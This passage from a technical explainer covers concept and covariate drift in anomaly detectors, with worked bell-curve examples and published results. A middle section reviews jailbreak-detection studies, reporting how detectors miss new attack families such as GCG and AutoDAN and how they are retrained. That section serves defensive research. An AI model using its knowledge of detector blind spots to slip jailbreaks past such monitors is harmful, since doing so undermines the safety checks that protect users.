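θᵢ is a parameter's old value and θᵢ* its new one. The importance Ωᵢ is larger if small changes to the parameter strongly affect the model's output on old inputs. Old inputs with low weights from the previous step count for little in this calculation, so the model can forget behaviour that is no longer normal while keeping what it learned from the rest.

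The five-bin test is coarse for detecting false alarms because they come from the very top of the score range. Suppose a new kind of harmless input makes up 2% of normal inputs and always raises an alarm, while the rest keep their old 1% false-positive rate. The overall false-positive rate triples to about 3%, but the top bin grows only from 20% to about 22% of normal inputs. With 1,000 inputs in each sample, the test would often miss this change.

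### What OWAD achieved, and what it cost

Han and colleagues tested OWAD on three detectors, each with real data spanning weeks or years. KitNET, the detector inside Kitsune, monitored traffic to decoy computers at Kyoto University. DeepLog monitored a supercomputer's logs over 214 days, and a third detector looked for suspicious logins in 58 days of records from Los Alamos National Laboratory.

The DeepLog experiment shows the errors most clearly. Each method updated the model once, using labels for at most 30% of the inputs set aside for updating. The researchers then tested each updated model on data from the same period as those inputs and from later periods. UNLEARN and Transcendent are earlier methods for handling drift.

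| Method | False alarms, first period | Missed anomalies, first period | False alarms, third period | Missed anomalies, third period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 2,404 | 135 | 6,585 | 39 |
| Retraining on old and new data | 2,238 | 233 | 6,213 | 28 |
| UNLEARN | 3,350 | 105 | 7,369 | 26 |
| Transcendent | 1,508 | 552 | 3,237 | 106 |
| OWAD | 1,491 | 120 | 2,519 | 35 |

Han and colleagues' claim that only OWAD reduced both kinds of error holds for the first period. In the third period, ordinary retraining also reduced both, but it removed only 6% of the false alarms, compared with 62% for OWAD.

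Unfortunately, none of the methods in the comparison simply resets the threshold, the alternative that takes the least effort. In the table, OWAD reduced both false alarms and misses, which a new threshold alone could not do, so it must have improved the ranking. Transcendent had fewer false alarms but four times as many misses in the first period, a result that a higher threshold might have produced without any new labels.

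On the Kyoto traffic, retraining with OWAD also improved the ranking. AUROC was higher than the original 2007 model's by 0.09 in 2011 and by 0.22 in 2013. These data do not isolate a change in normal behaviour, because attacks on the decoy computers could also have changed over those years.

Han and colleagues estimated that good results required labels for about 10% of the new inputs in the Kyoto experiment, 30% in the DeepLog experiment and 5% in the login experiment. This meant labelling 5,000 traffic records a year for Kyoto, but fewer than a thousand log entries in the first period for DeepLog, because many entries were identical. Updating DeepLog in the first period gave an F-score (a combined measure of precision and detection) of about 0.65 in the third period, while waiting until the second period to update gave less than 0.45.

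How much analysts have to label also depends on how accurately a system identifies the inputs that have changed. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026) reports that only 1,357 of 42,875 sampled traffic records in a company network had shifted from one month to the next. But in a separate test where few records had changed, the system classified only 81% of the records correctly. At that error rate, analysts in the company network would also have to label about 8,000 unchanged records.

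Han and colleagues also tried OWAD for 18 weeks on logs from a Chinese power grid. They report results for three devices, with an update in week 9 for the two where OWAD found a shift.

| Device | False alarms, week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18 without update | Week 18 after updating in week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 25 | 79 | No update |
| B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | 154 |
| C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | 98 |

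The selected logs helped the operators find the causes. On device B, the number of users and their file transfers had changed greatly. Device C started its services in a different order after a system update. For device A, OWAD selected about 200 log entries, which one operator labelled and explained in half an hour.

The trial measured only false alarms, because nobody knew which anomalies had occurred. It therefore gives no evidence about detection, since a detector that never raised an alarm would have had a perfect result. Device A's false alarms rose more than fivefold, yet the test found no shift in week 18 (p = 0.26), perhaps because five bins are too coarse to show a change near the threshold.

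### Following a moving normal pattern

Sensor readings and other time series can drift continuously, which makes it tempting to let the detector update itself without any labels. Kim, Park and Choo (2023), in *When Model Meets New Normals*, do this in two ways. First, they subtract a moving average from the readings, so that the autoencoder only has to reconstruct the deviations from the current trend. After each window of readings, the average becomes

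new average = γ · old average + (1 − γ) · mean of the latest window

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the average moves. Second, they update the autoencoder after each window, using only the points that scored below the threshold.

Subtracting the trend and updating the model together raised AUROC from 0.645 to 0.801 on one channel of telemetry from a Mars mission. They also raised the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision across all detection rates, from 0.061 to 0.575. Subtracting the trend alone gave an area of 0.124, and updating the model alone gave 0.060, so most of the gain required both. On card payments, where there was little drift, AUROC stayed at 0.943. Kim and colleagues chose several series for their strong drift, so these gains are not typical of all time series.

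The method was also not enough for very large changes. On the Kyoto traffic from 2014 and 2015, it raised AUROC from 0.208 to 0.424, which is still worse than random ranking. Han and colleagues found that UDP traffic had grown from about 1% of records in 2006–2010 to more than 85% in 2014 and 2015.

A moving average follows faults as well as harmless trends. Suppose a fault raises a sensor's reading by 10 units and γ is 0.9. After ten windows the average has risen by about 6.5 units, so the reading is only 3.5 units above it and may no longer raise an alarm. Repairing the fault then leaves the normal reading 6.5 units below the average, which may raise a false alarm. *Diffusion-Induced Spatial Attention Overlapping Community Detection* (2026) warns that a detector in a computer network may find the start of an anomaly quickly and then stop raising alerts as it adapts to the altered network.

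Updating only on low-scoring points reduces this risk, but it excludes the new normal inputs that raise false alarms, which are the ones the model most needs to learn. An anomaly that scores just below the threshold still goes into the update. Kim and colleagues accept that it is hard to tell an anomaly from a new kind of normal input, and suggest asking people to label some of the data.

*Catching Every Ripple* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adapts both the score and the threshold. When an input looks unfamiliar, a second neural network adjusts the autoencoder's weights for that input. This may help with new normal inputs, but unfamiliar inputs include anomalies, and the adjustment could lower their scores too. The threshold is a quantile of recent scores that the detector itself classed as normal. Because this sample has the same flaw as the unflagged inputs discussed earlier, the threshold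 does not limit the false-positive rate to a chosen value, although Zhu and colleagues state that it does. A further correction can raise the threshold when uncertain inputs score well below it. Raising the threshold can only increase the number of missed anomalies, although the paper describes the correction as a guard against them.

A detector can also store several normal patterns and switch between them. A rapid heartbeat, for example, is normal when someone is running but may be a warning sign when they are standing still. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Park, Chiang and Milani, 2025) describes AnDri, a system that stores typical stretches of a time series and treats each as active only while similar stretches occur often enough in the recent data. The anomaly score is the distance to the nearest active pattern. If an old pattern returns, such as summer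 rainfall, AnDri can reactivate it without relearning it.

AnDri adds a new pattern only if no stored pattern is active and the recent data contain a large enough group of similar stretches. This keeps out isolated anomalies, and patterns that stop recurring become inactive. But a fault or attack that displaces the normal patterns and repeats for long enough meets the same conditions as a new normal pattern. Park and colleagues call this ambiguity inherent wherever drift and anomalies occur together. Repetition alone cannot distinguish the two cases, so someone has to supply outside information, such as a maintenance record or a label.

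### When the update contains only normal data

Much of this research aims to keep anomalies out of the update. *When Normality Shifts* (2026), for example, sets this goal for detectors that work on tabular data. *When Normal-Only Updates Are Not Enough* (Mao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines what would happen if the update contained no anomalies.

They ran an autoencoder on nine families of time-series data, with four optimiser settings and five random starts, for 180 combinations in all. In each, they compared the original detector with two versions that updated themselves as data arrived. One learned from points that scored below a fixed threshold, as a real system might. The other learned only from points the benchmark labelled as normal, using labels a real system would not have. They counted a gain as clear if the area under the precision–recall curve rose by more than 0.5 percentage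 points.

| Result | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Both versions gave a clear gain | 27 |
| Only the version with perfect selection did | 63 |
| Neither did | 90 |

Better selection would therefore have helped in many cases, but in half of the 180 combinations even perfect selection gave no clear gain. The effect of updating on normal points alone varied greatly between datasets, averaging +45 percentage points on one set of water-quality data and −9 on Daphnet, which contains readings from sensors worn by people with Parkinson's disease. The overall proportions are uncertain because the combinations come from only nine families of data. The 95% confidence interval for the share with no clear gain is 19% to 81%.

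In all 180 combinations, the updates reduced the autoencoder's reconstruction error on the normal points it was learning from, yet detection got worse in 75 of them. An operator monitoring only the error on normal data would have missed this decline. An update that lowers the error on new normal points may also lower it on anomalies, and the ranking depends on which error falls further. Mao and colleagues found larger gains in detection where the updates lowered the scores of suspicious-looking normal points more than those of inconspicuous anomalies, although this pattern held mainly between datasets and only weakly within them.

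## When anomalies or their definition change

A change in normal behaviour usually causes extra false alarms, which show the operator that something is wrong. When only the anomalies change, normal inputs keep their old scores and the false-positive rate stays on target, so a detector can stop catching anomalies without any visible sign.

### Attackers who blend in

Suppose attackers learn to imitate ordinary users, and the mean score of anomalies in the bell-curve example falls from 3 to 0.5. Normal scores stay centred on 0 and the base rate stays at 0.1%. At the old threshold of 2.326, the false-positive rate is still 1%, but the detection rate falls from 75% to 3.4%. Total alarms fall from 10,740 to about 10,020 per million events, a drop an operator could easily mistake for ordinary variation.

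Recalibration changes nothing here, because a fresh reference set of normal inputs gives the same threshold as before. Catching 75% of anomalies would require lowering the threshold to −0.174, where 57% of normal inputs raise alarms. Per million events, the detector would raise about 568,000 false alarms and 750 true ones. An operator who weighs false alarms against missed attacks as before should instead raise the threshold to 5.2, but the detector would then be nearly useless, catching about one anomaly in 800,000.

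Retraining on the same feature doesn't help either. The ratio of the anomalies' density to the normal inputs' density is now

p₁(x)/p₀(x) = e^(0.5x − 0.125)

This still rises with x, so a threshold on x is still the best rule, and only new information can improve detection. By the calculation used earlier for the second feature z, δ must now be about 2.96 to bring detection back to 75% at a 1% false-positive rate, so the new feature would have to provide nearly all the separation between normal and anomalous cases.

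### Attackers who switch sides

Suppose the mean score of anomalies moves from 3 to −3. This could happen to a fraud detector that scores card payments by size, if thieves switch from unusually large purchases to unusually small ones. The density ratio becomes e^(−3x − 4.5), which falls as x rises, so the detector now ranks inputs in exactly the wrong order.

| Mean anomaly score | Inputs flagged | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
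|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (before the drift) | 2.326 or higher | 1% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 2.326 or higher | 1% | 3.4% |
| 0.5 | −0.174 or higher | 57% | 75% |
| −3 | 2.326 or higher | 1% | about 1 in 20 million |
| −3 | −3.674 or higher | 99.99% | 75% |
| −3 | −2.326 or lower | 1% | 75% |

After the fraud switches to low values, no threshold on the old score is useful, but the feature is still as informative as before. A model retrained on examples of the new fraud would learn to flag low values, and would catch 75% of it at a 1% false-positive rate. Retraining on the same feature is therefore enough in this case, although the operator would need a new feature if attackers blended in with normal activity.

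If only half of the thieves switch, the best rule flags values at least 2.576 from zero in either direction. It catches 66% of the fraud, compared with 37% for the old rule. The old score's AUROC would be 0.5, the same as random ranking, even though the feature still contains plenty of information about fraud. A detector that learned only from normal payments might have used the two-sided rule from the start. It would have caught 66% of the fraud instead of 75% before the drift, but its detection rate would not have fallen when the thieves switched.

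Detectors of generated content and malware show how quickly real anomalies can change. *Revisiting Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports on detectors trained on fake images from a sequence of image generators and tested on later ones. Even with the best training strategy, they did no better than chance within three steps of the sequence. *DRIFT* (2026) examines detectors for domain names that malware generates automatically to contact its operators. Three such detectors missed a sharply higher share of malicious names as the time since training grew. Even models trained on 2023 data, which started with low error rates, got much worse within one or two years, so yearly retraining gave only short-lived gains.

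### When the definition changes

A new content policy or law can change which inputs count as anomalies while the inputs and their scores stay the same. When the company banned personal laptops, more inputs counted as anomalies, and the detection rate fell while the false-positive rate did not change.

A looser definition has a different effect. Suppose 5% of posts on a social network break its rules, and 4% of all posts do so only because they contain swearing. Scores follow the usual bell curves, with a mean of 0 for permitted posts and 3 for forbidden ones, and the threshold is 2.326. The network then decides to allow swearing. The detector raises the same alarms as before, but many of them are now false, and the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 4.0%. To return it to 1%, the operator must raise the threshold to about 3.69, which lowers detection of the posts that are still forbidden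 from 75% to 25%. The detector gives swearing and the remaining offences the same range of scores, so no threshold can separate them.

Relabelling is easier after a change of definition than after most other drifts. If users keep posting as before, the stored posts still represent current traffic, and moderators can apply the new policy to them. In this example they would need to review only the posts that broke the old rules. The relabelled posts can serve as a reference set for a new threshold and as training data for a new model.

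*Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) explains why many moderation systems need this relabelling. Traditionally, people label examples according to written guidelines, and a model learns the policy only from those labelled examples. Changing the policy therefore means changing the labels and retraining the model. The alternative is to give a language model the policy in its input.

*CoPE* (2025) trained a small language model to label content this way. The training data included about 15 to 25 variants of each policy, some of which differed only in a detail, such as whether a hate-speech policy protected a particular group, with the same content labelled under each variant. Because the same post often had contradictory labels, the model could not succeed by memorising posts and had to use the policy text. In *Case as Judge* (2026), the operator instead adapts a moderation system to a new policy by updating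 an external library of cases, without retraining any model.

These designs give the detector the policy as an extra input, like adding the staff rota to the login detector. A policy change is concept drift for a detector that receives only the post, but when the detector also receives the policy, the change is in its inputs, and the correct answer for a given post and policy stays the same. The detector still has to interpret the new wording correctly, and its scores will change with the policy, so the operator should also check the threshold.

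### Does concept drift defeat recalibration?

We can use the bell-curve example to test the common claim that recalibration restores the false-positive rate after covariate drift but not after concept drift. In each row of the table below, the operator sets a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate using one of three reference sets, each large enough to make sampling error negligible. The middle columns give the resulting false-positive rate. The last column gives the detection rate when the reference set consists of current normal inputs, labelled under the current definition.

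| Drift | Current normal inputs | Old normal inputs | Old normal inputs, reweighted | Detection rate (was 75%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate drift towards high scores | 1% | 9.2% | 1% | 75% |
| Normal mean moves from 0 to 1 | 1% | 9.2% | 1.4% | 37% |
| Anomaly mean moves from 3 to 0.5 | 1% | 1% | 1.05% | 3.4% |
| Base rate rises from 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.6% | 75% |
| Social network allows swearing | 1% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 25% |

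The claim is false when the threshold is recalibrated on current, correctly labelled normal inputs. The false-positive rate then returns to 1% in every row, although all but the first involve concept drift.

The claim is closer to true for old labels, but reweighting them is exactly right only for the covariate drift. Reweighting does nothing after the policy change, because the mix of posts has not changed and every weight is 1. When the base rate rises, it makes things worse, as in the login example, because it treats the additional anomalies as a change in normal behaviour. The claim probably comes from research on reweighting methods, whose guarantees assume covariate drift.

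Some concept drift leaves normal inputs unchanged, as when the anomalies move or become more common. The old reference set then still gives the correct threshold. But an operator who has only old labels cannot be sure that the drift was of this kind, so old labels offer no general guarantee after concept drift.

Reweighting can also fail even when its assumption holds. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, estimated the weights by training a model to tell old inputs from new ones, using the long lists of numbers that safety classifiers compute from a text. For three of the four classifiers, the model separated old from new perfectly, which pushed every weight down to the method's minimum. All the old inputs therefore counted equally, as if there had been no reweighting, and no error message appeared. Compressing each list to 32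 numbers helped in the one type of shift where Leong measured the effect.

The last column shows the losses that recalibration cannot repair with any reference set. Recalibration moves the detector along its ROC curve, and three of the five drifts have lowered that curve. Among the concept drifts, the rise in the base rate is an exception. It preserves the order of the anomaly probabilities, as Scott's condition requires, and detection stays at 75%. But the condition guarantees only that the old score is still the best one for the same features. The drift in which attackers blend in also satisfies the condition, and the best available score then catches 3.4% of anomalies.

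### Ten months of jailbreaks

The worked cases assume sudden changes, but real attacks may change gradually enough for a detector to keep up. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested this in *JailbreaksOverTime*, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts came from real chatbot conversations, and most of the jailbreaks came from a website where users voted for the ones that worked. The researchers sampled ten jailbreaks a day, favouring those that were popular or quickly gaining votes, and combined them with harmful requests.

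Researchers trained a language model with three billion parameters to detect jailbreaks, using labelled prompts from the first month. Without further training, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. They compared this detector with two versions that they retrained every week, one on human labels for all earlier prompts and the other on its own labels for each week's prompts.

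| Training | Prompts that people label | Detection at 1% false positives | Detection at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month only | First month | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Weekly, with human labels | All | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Weekly, with its own labels | First month | 99.8% | 99.7% |

Because the comparison holds the false-positive rate fixed, a badly placed threshold cannot explain the difference. The detector without retraining had become worse at ranking prompts, and retraining fixed this without new human labels. Labelling every prompt in this small dataset would have meant checking about 540 a week, and Piet and colleagues consider full labelling infeasible for a real service.

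Self-labelling worked only when the detector started with few errors and was retrained often. Otherwise, it trained on too many of its own labelling errors. When the initial training data covered one week instead of one month, weekly retraining on the detector's own labels gave 97.5% detection at 1% false positives, slightly less than the 98.0% without retraining. Retraining every two months lowered this to 96.3%, while human labels kept it at 99.7%.

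Self-labelling was also easier on this data than it would be on most live services. The jailbreaks from the website were based on only 76 templates, so many attacks each week closely resembled earlier ones. Jailbreaks also made up 17% of all prompts. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the detector would label about 20 harmless prompts as jailbreaks, along with nearly 3,900 real jailbreaks. If jailbreaks made up 0.1% of prompts instead, about half of the prompts it labelled as jailbreaks would be harmless.

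The self-labelling detector missed most attacks of a completely new kind. Piet and colleagues tested it on jailbreaks from two automated methods that were absent from the training data, and it caught 12% of those from GCG and 9% of those from AutoDAN. They also built a second system that detects jailbreaks by their effect instead of their wording. When a prompt has drawn a harmful answer, the system replaces the request inside it with each of ten other harmful requests. If the answers cover at least five categories of harm, it flags the prompt as a jailbreak. This system caught 59% of the GCG attacks and 40% of the AutoDAN attacks. On the main dataset it caught only 81.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, so it is better suited to finding new attacks for people to label than to replacing the detector.

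Piet and colleagues call the change in jailbreaks concept drift, but they also assume that the correct label for a given prompt never changes. Under that assumption, the change is covariate drift for a detector that takes the whole prompt as input. The ranking still got worse because many jailbreaks were unlike anything in the first month, so the detector had no sound basis for ranking them. If we describe each prompt only by its score, the same change is concept drift, because a prompt with a low score has become more likely to be an attack.

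### Retraining for one threat at a time

Later work focuses on the new kinds of attack that self-labelling misses. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes a detector that monitors incoming attacks and signals when they seem to come from a new source, so that staff can investigate, add it to the known sources or recalibrate. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) presents a jailbreak detector that updates itself on prompts that look unlike its training data.

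*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has updated a commercial detector at the security company Sangfor since April 2026. The system handles new jailbreak techniques and harmful topics the detector had never learned to recognise. Staff first confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training prompts, half harmful and half harmless. For a new topic, the harmless prompts cover the same subject as the harmful ones, but with a different aim, such as discouraging gambling instead of facilitating it. The detector therefore has to learn what the user wants rather than rely on the subject alone.

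Two of the threats show that an outdated detector can fail in opposite directions. The figures come from test sets built around each threat, so the false-positive rates do not apply to ordinary traffic.

| Threat | Detection before | False positives before | Detection after | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with gambling | 42.6% | 17.8% | 98.9% | 1.5% |
| Harmful requests framed as role-play | 97.4% | 66.9% | 97.7% | 1.7% |

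The old detector missed most requests for help with gambling. It caught nearly all harmful role-play, but only because it flagged most harmless role-play too. Retraining fixed both problems, and the F-score never ended more than 0.3 points below its original level on any of six general safety benchmarks.

The choice of training examples affected detection. When Ming and colleagues kept only the gambling prompts that the old detector had misclassified or classified with low confidence, the new one caught 89.9% at a false-positive rate of 8.8%. Adding some of the easy prompts gave the much better results in the table. Piet and colleagues also found that retraining on only the most uncertain half of each week's data lowered detection from 99.8% to 97.8%.

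An update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. In two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. Staff had to take over the other, an attack in a language with little training data, because the language models wrote poor examples in that language.

AdaptiveGuard still depends on somebody noticing the threat. Ming and colleagues also tested it on misinformation about territorial sovereignty, which looks like ordinary text. The misinformation never triggered an update, and AdaptiveGuard's F-score was 19%, compared with 99% for Ming and colleagues' own system.

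### Combining old anomalies with a few new ones

Soon after a drift, an operator may have thousands of old anomalies and only a few dozen new ones. Training on the new ones alone wastes data, but training on everything can produce a detector for attacks that no longer happen. Neyman-Pearson transfer learning uses both sets to catch as many new anomalies as possible while keeping the false-positive rate below a limit.

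Kalan and Kpotufe show that very different anomalies can have the same best rule, and they illustrate this with bell curves of equal width. In the example of the attackers who blended in, the best rule at a 1% false-positive rate is to flag scores above 2.326, whether the anomalies are centred on 3 or on 0.5. Old examples therefore still lead to the right rule, even though it catches few of the new attacks. If the attackers' scores instead move to the other side of the normal scores, old examples lead to a rule that catches almost none of the new attacks.

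Old anomalies can be less informative than new ones even when the same rule is best for detecting both. In one of Kalan and Kpotufe's examples, new anomalies are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the best rule flags that whole interval. A rule that mistakenly flags only values above 0.1 misses 10% of them. If the old anomalies have a density of 3x² on the same interval, the mistaken rule misses only 0.1% of those, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about one that reveals the mistake.

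Kalan and Kpotufe prove a limit on how well any method can do in general. In the worst case, its miss rate on new anomalies exceeds the lowest achievable one by at least a constant times

min{ Δ + (d/n_old)^(1/(2ρ)), (d/n_new)^(1/2) }

Here n_old and n_new are the numbers of old and new anomalies, and d measures how flexible the family of rules is. Δ is the additional share of new anomalies that operators miss if they use the best rule for the old ones. The exponent ρ, which is 3 in the example with the interval, measures how faintly the old anomalies reflect mistakes that matter for the new ones. If Δ is 0 and ρ is 1, an old anomaly is worth as much as a new one. With d = 10 and ρ = 3, 2,500 old anomalies are worth about 63 new ones, ignoring constants. More old data can't reduce Δ, so once Δ is larger than (d/n_new)^(1/2), the operator should ignore the old anomalies.

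Operators do not know Δ or ρ, so a practical method has to judge the old data by results. Kalan, Neugut and Kpotufe (2025) do this in *Transfer Neyman-Pearson Algorithm for Outlier Detection*:

1. Train a series of models that give the old anomalies different weights, from zero to 100 times the weight of the new ones. Adjust each model until its false-positive rate is close to the limit.
2. Find the model that misses the fewest new anomalies. Discard every model whose miss rate on them is higher by more than 0.5/√n_new, which is 7 percentage points for 50 new anomalies.
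3. From the remaining models, choose the one that misses the fewest old anomalies.

The second step protects against misleading old data by eliminating models that do well only on old anomalies. The third step uses the large old sample to choose between models when the new sample is too small to distinguish them reliably.

The researchers tested the algorithm with 50 new anomalies, 2,500 old ones and 4,000 normal examples. "Old" and "new" refer to different places or groups of people, not different times. The limit on false positives was 10% for the loan data and 5% for the other data. The table gives detection rates averaged over ten runs.

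| Task | New anomalies only | Old anomalies only | Both, simply pooled | Transfer algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain, first pair of neighbouring regions | 71% | 60% | 61% | 74% |
| Heavy rain, second group of neighbouring regions | 74% | 78% | 78% | 82% |
| Heavy rain, United States and Africa | 60% | 30% | 28% | 63% |
| Loan defaults, younger and older borrowers | 17% | 17% | 16% | 43% |
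| Artificial data, old and new anomalies identical | 40% | 58% | 58% | 55% |

Pooling did the most harm when the old data came from another continent. The 2,500 misleading examples outweighed the 50 relevant ones, and detection fell from 60% to 28%. The algorithm avoided this loss, although its three-point advantage over new data alone is within the variation between runs. On the artificial data, where pooling is ideal, the algorithm scored three points lower than pooling because it combines the data more cautiously. The algorithm gained the most on the loan data, where either set of anomalies alone gave a detector little better than flagging borrowers at random.

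This algorithm assumes that normal inputs have not changed. The later method by Kalan and colleagues drops that assumption, and it also uses old normal inputs to help meet the false-positive limit. They tested it on rainfall data with 40 new examples of each class and a 10% limit. When the old data were informative, it kept closer to the limit and missed fewer cases of heavy rain than training on the new examples alone. It did about as well as training on the new examples alone when the old data were uninformative.

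## What can be learned without new labels

Labels for new inputs often arrive late. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) puts the delay at 30 to 180 days for fraud and one to three years for consumer loans. The inputs and their scores are available immediately, so operators usually monitor those first. The common checks compare a sample of new inputs with a sample from a period when the detector worked well.

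| Check | What goes in | What comes out | What an alarm means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-feature test | Old and new values of one feature | The gap between their distributions | That feature's distribution has changed |
| Joint test | Old and new values of all features | A distance between the two samples | Some feature or combination of features has changed |
| Old-versus-new classifier | All features, with each input marked old or new | How well a model tells the two apart | The inputs have changed in a way the model can recognise |
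| Score test | The detector's old and new scores | The gap between their distributions | The scores have changed, so the number of alarms may have too |

### How the checks work

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test applies to a single numerical feature. At every value, it compares the share of old inputs at or below that value with the share of new ones, and its statistic D is the largest difference. With n inputs in each sample, a D above about 1.36·√(2/n) is significant at the 5% level. This cutoff is 0.061 for samples of 1,000 and 0.0019 for samples of a million.

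The population stability index (PSI) is common in credit scoring. It sorts the values into bins, often ten bins that each hold a tenth of the old inputs, and compares the old share pᵢ of each bin with the new share qᵢ:

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)·ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

By convention, a PSI above 0.2 counts as drift. When night logins rose from 0.98% to 9.98% of all logins in the earlier example, the PSI for time of day was 0.22, just high enough to count as drift.

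PSI measures the size of a change, while the KS test measures how easily chance could explain it. In large samples, almost any change is statistically significant, including changes too small to matter. Solozobov cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every KS test was highly significant but none of the differences mattered in practice.

Single-feature tests miss changes in how features combine. Suppose the company's nine night workers swap shifts with nine day workers, and nobody updates the rota. The share of logins at night stays the same, and so does the share from accounts listed as night-shift. But night logins from accounts listed as day-shift, which used to be rare, are now common.

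A joint test can detect this. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), one of the best known, uses a measure of similarity k between two inputs, which is 1 if they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

MMD² = average k between two old inputs + average k between two new inputs − 2 · average k between an old and a new input

If old and new inputs come from the same distribution, all three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. A permutation test like OWAD's shows whether a larger value could be due to chance. Comparing every pair of inputs is slow, so Tan and colleagues split the data into small batches and apply a t-test to the distances between batches. With 5,000 inputs in 50 batches of 100, this takes about 50,000 times fewer operations than a test with 1,000 permutations of the full samples.

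The classifier check tests whether a model can tell old inputs from new ones. The operator labels each old input 0 and each new one 1, trains the model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. An AUROC of 0.5 means that the model cannot tell them apart. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) provides the theory behind this check. The distribution of the data drifts exactly when the data and the time of observation are statistically dependent, so that knowing an input helps to predict when it arrived. The features that the classifier relies on also show where to look for the cause.

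Score tests apply a KS test or PSI to the detector's output. They do not detect input changes that leave the scores unaffected, so they are the most relevant of these checks to the number of alarms. Shire and Kim's estimated-rate check instead rescores stored prompts, so it detects changes in the model rather than in the inputs.

### False alarms about drift

A drift monitor can itself raise false alarms. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) measured how often this happens when nothing has changed. The study used about 30,000 census records with 14 features and compared a random batch with a fixed reference set every day for 30 days. A separate test gradually raised people's recorded ages by 20 years. The results are averages over five runs.

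| Monitor | False-alarm days in 30, batches of 50 | Batches of 100 | Batches of 150 | Batches of 200 | Days with an alarm during real drift, batches of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI above 0.2 | 30 | 29 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 84% |
| Classifier with AUROC of 0.6 or more | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 46% |
| KS test at 5% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 90% |
| MMD test at 5% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0% |

PSI did badly on small batches because its threshold doesn't change with sample size. With ten bins and a large reference set, random variation alone gives an average PSI of about 9/n for a batch of n inputs. For a batch of 50, that is 0.18, which is almost at the threshold even when nothing has changed. For a batch of 200, it is 0.045. In Singh's tests, PSI raised no false alarms on batches of 300 or more inputs.

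MMD had few false alarms, but it missed the large change in age on every day. Only one of the 14 features drifted, and a joint test with default settings can miss a change in one feature when the others stay the same.

The low counts for the KS test are harder to explain. Even a single test at the 5% level should raise an average of 1.5 false alarms in 30 days. If a monitor tests 14 independent features and any of them can trigger an alarm, the chance of a false alarm is

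1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 51% per day

or about 15 days in 30. Singh's KS monitor must have been much more cautious than that, so its record is a poor guide to what a dashboard with a separate test for each feature would do.

The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 14 features, each test uses a level of 0.36%, and the chance of a false alarm on a given day is at most 5%. Over 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm can still reach 79%. Limiting that chance to 5% over the month means dividing by all 420 tests, which makes small drifts much harder to detect. Singh writes that the correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the full results show the same number of false alarms with and without it at every batch size, so the experiment does not support that claim.

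*Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) describes the conformal test martingale, which doesn't require fixing the number of tests in advance. It compares the score of each new input with all earlier scores to get a conformal p-value. Without drift, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The monitor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against this pattern. For example, it could multiply the stake by 0.5/√p after each input, which gives a factor of 5 for p = 0.01 and a factor of 0.5 for p = 1. If there is no drift, the average factor is 1, so the bet is fair, and by Ville's inequality the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. An operator who sets the alarm at 20 can therefore check the stake after every input for years and still have at most a 5% chance of any false alarm.

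### What the inputs cannot show

None of these checks can detect a change in P(Y | X) if the inputs stay the same. The proof takes a few lines. Let T be anything a monitor computes from n inputs, such as a KS statistic, an average score or the AUROC of a classifier, and suppose it raises an alarm when T lies in some region R. Then

probability of an alarm = sum of P(x₁, …, xₙ) over all samples for which T is in R

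The right-hand side contains no labels, so if the drift leaves the distribution of the inputs unchanged, the probability of an alarm stays the same, however much P(Y | X) has changed. A monitor with a 5% chance of a false alarm therefore has a 5% chance of an alarm after such a drift. Combining several monitors, using the detector's confidence, or using the disagreement between two models does not help, because these are also computed from the inputs.

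Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, states a more general limit, using a quantity δ called the total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions of the n inputs give to any event. Since an alarm is such an event,

probability of an alarm after the drift − probability of a false alarm ≤ δ

When δ is 0, we get the result above. Sanderink adds that δ must cover the whole sample, because inputs can start to depend on each other in a new way even if each input looks the same on its own.

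The company's ban on personal laptops and the social network's decision to allow swearing both had a δ of 0 until people changed their behaviour. When attackers blend in, δ is above 0 but may be tiny. In the earlier example, where anomalies made up 0.1% of inputs and their mean score fell from 3 to 0.5, the largest gap between the old and new score distributions is 0.0008. A KS test would need about six million inputs in each sample for a gap of that size to be significant.

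Counting only high scores detects the change better. Scores above 3.5 fall from 541 to 234 per million inputs, so a sample of 100,000 would contain about 23 instead of 54. But it would also contain about 23 if the attacks had stopped, so the operator could see that something had changed without knowing whether attacks were still going undetected.

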